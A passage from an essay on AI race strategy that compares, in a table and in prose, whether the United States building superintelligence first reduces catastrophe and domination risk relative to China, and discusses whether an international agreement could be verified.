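| A Chinese project has a 30% chance | 4 points | 14 points | less than 3.5 times as bad |
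| A Chinese project has a 50% chance | none | 10 points | any number of times as bad |
| As in the first row, but building also brings a 5% chance of an American dictatorship as bad as Chinese rule | 8 points | 13 points | less than 1.6 times as bad |
| As in the first row, but an agreement cuts the chance that China builds from 20% to 5% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points | less than half as bad |

If catastrophe means extinction, and extinction is at least 10 times as bad as Chinese rule, building first makes sense only in the third row. The case for building first then depends on the belief that a Chinese project would be far more dangerous than an American one. Amodei made a similar claim when he wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were preventing. He may be right, but the incident that frightened him in the summer of 2026 involved an American company's AI, and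 he acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

The table also assumes that China cannot dominate the United States if the United States builds first. Theft or a Chinese attack on the project could make that false. Building first would then remove less of the domination risk in every row, and it might add a risk of war.

In the last row, building is worse even for a government that thinks Chinese rule is as bad as extinction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are trying to bring about that situation. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty could bring it about without a threat of force, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that an agreement would be easier to verify because a project to build superintelligence would need too much electricity,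 equipment and staff to hide easily.
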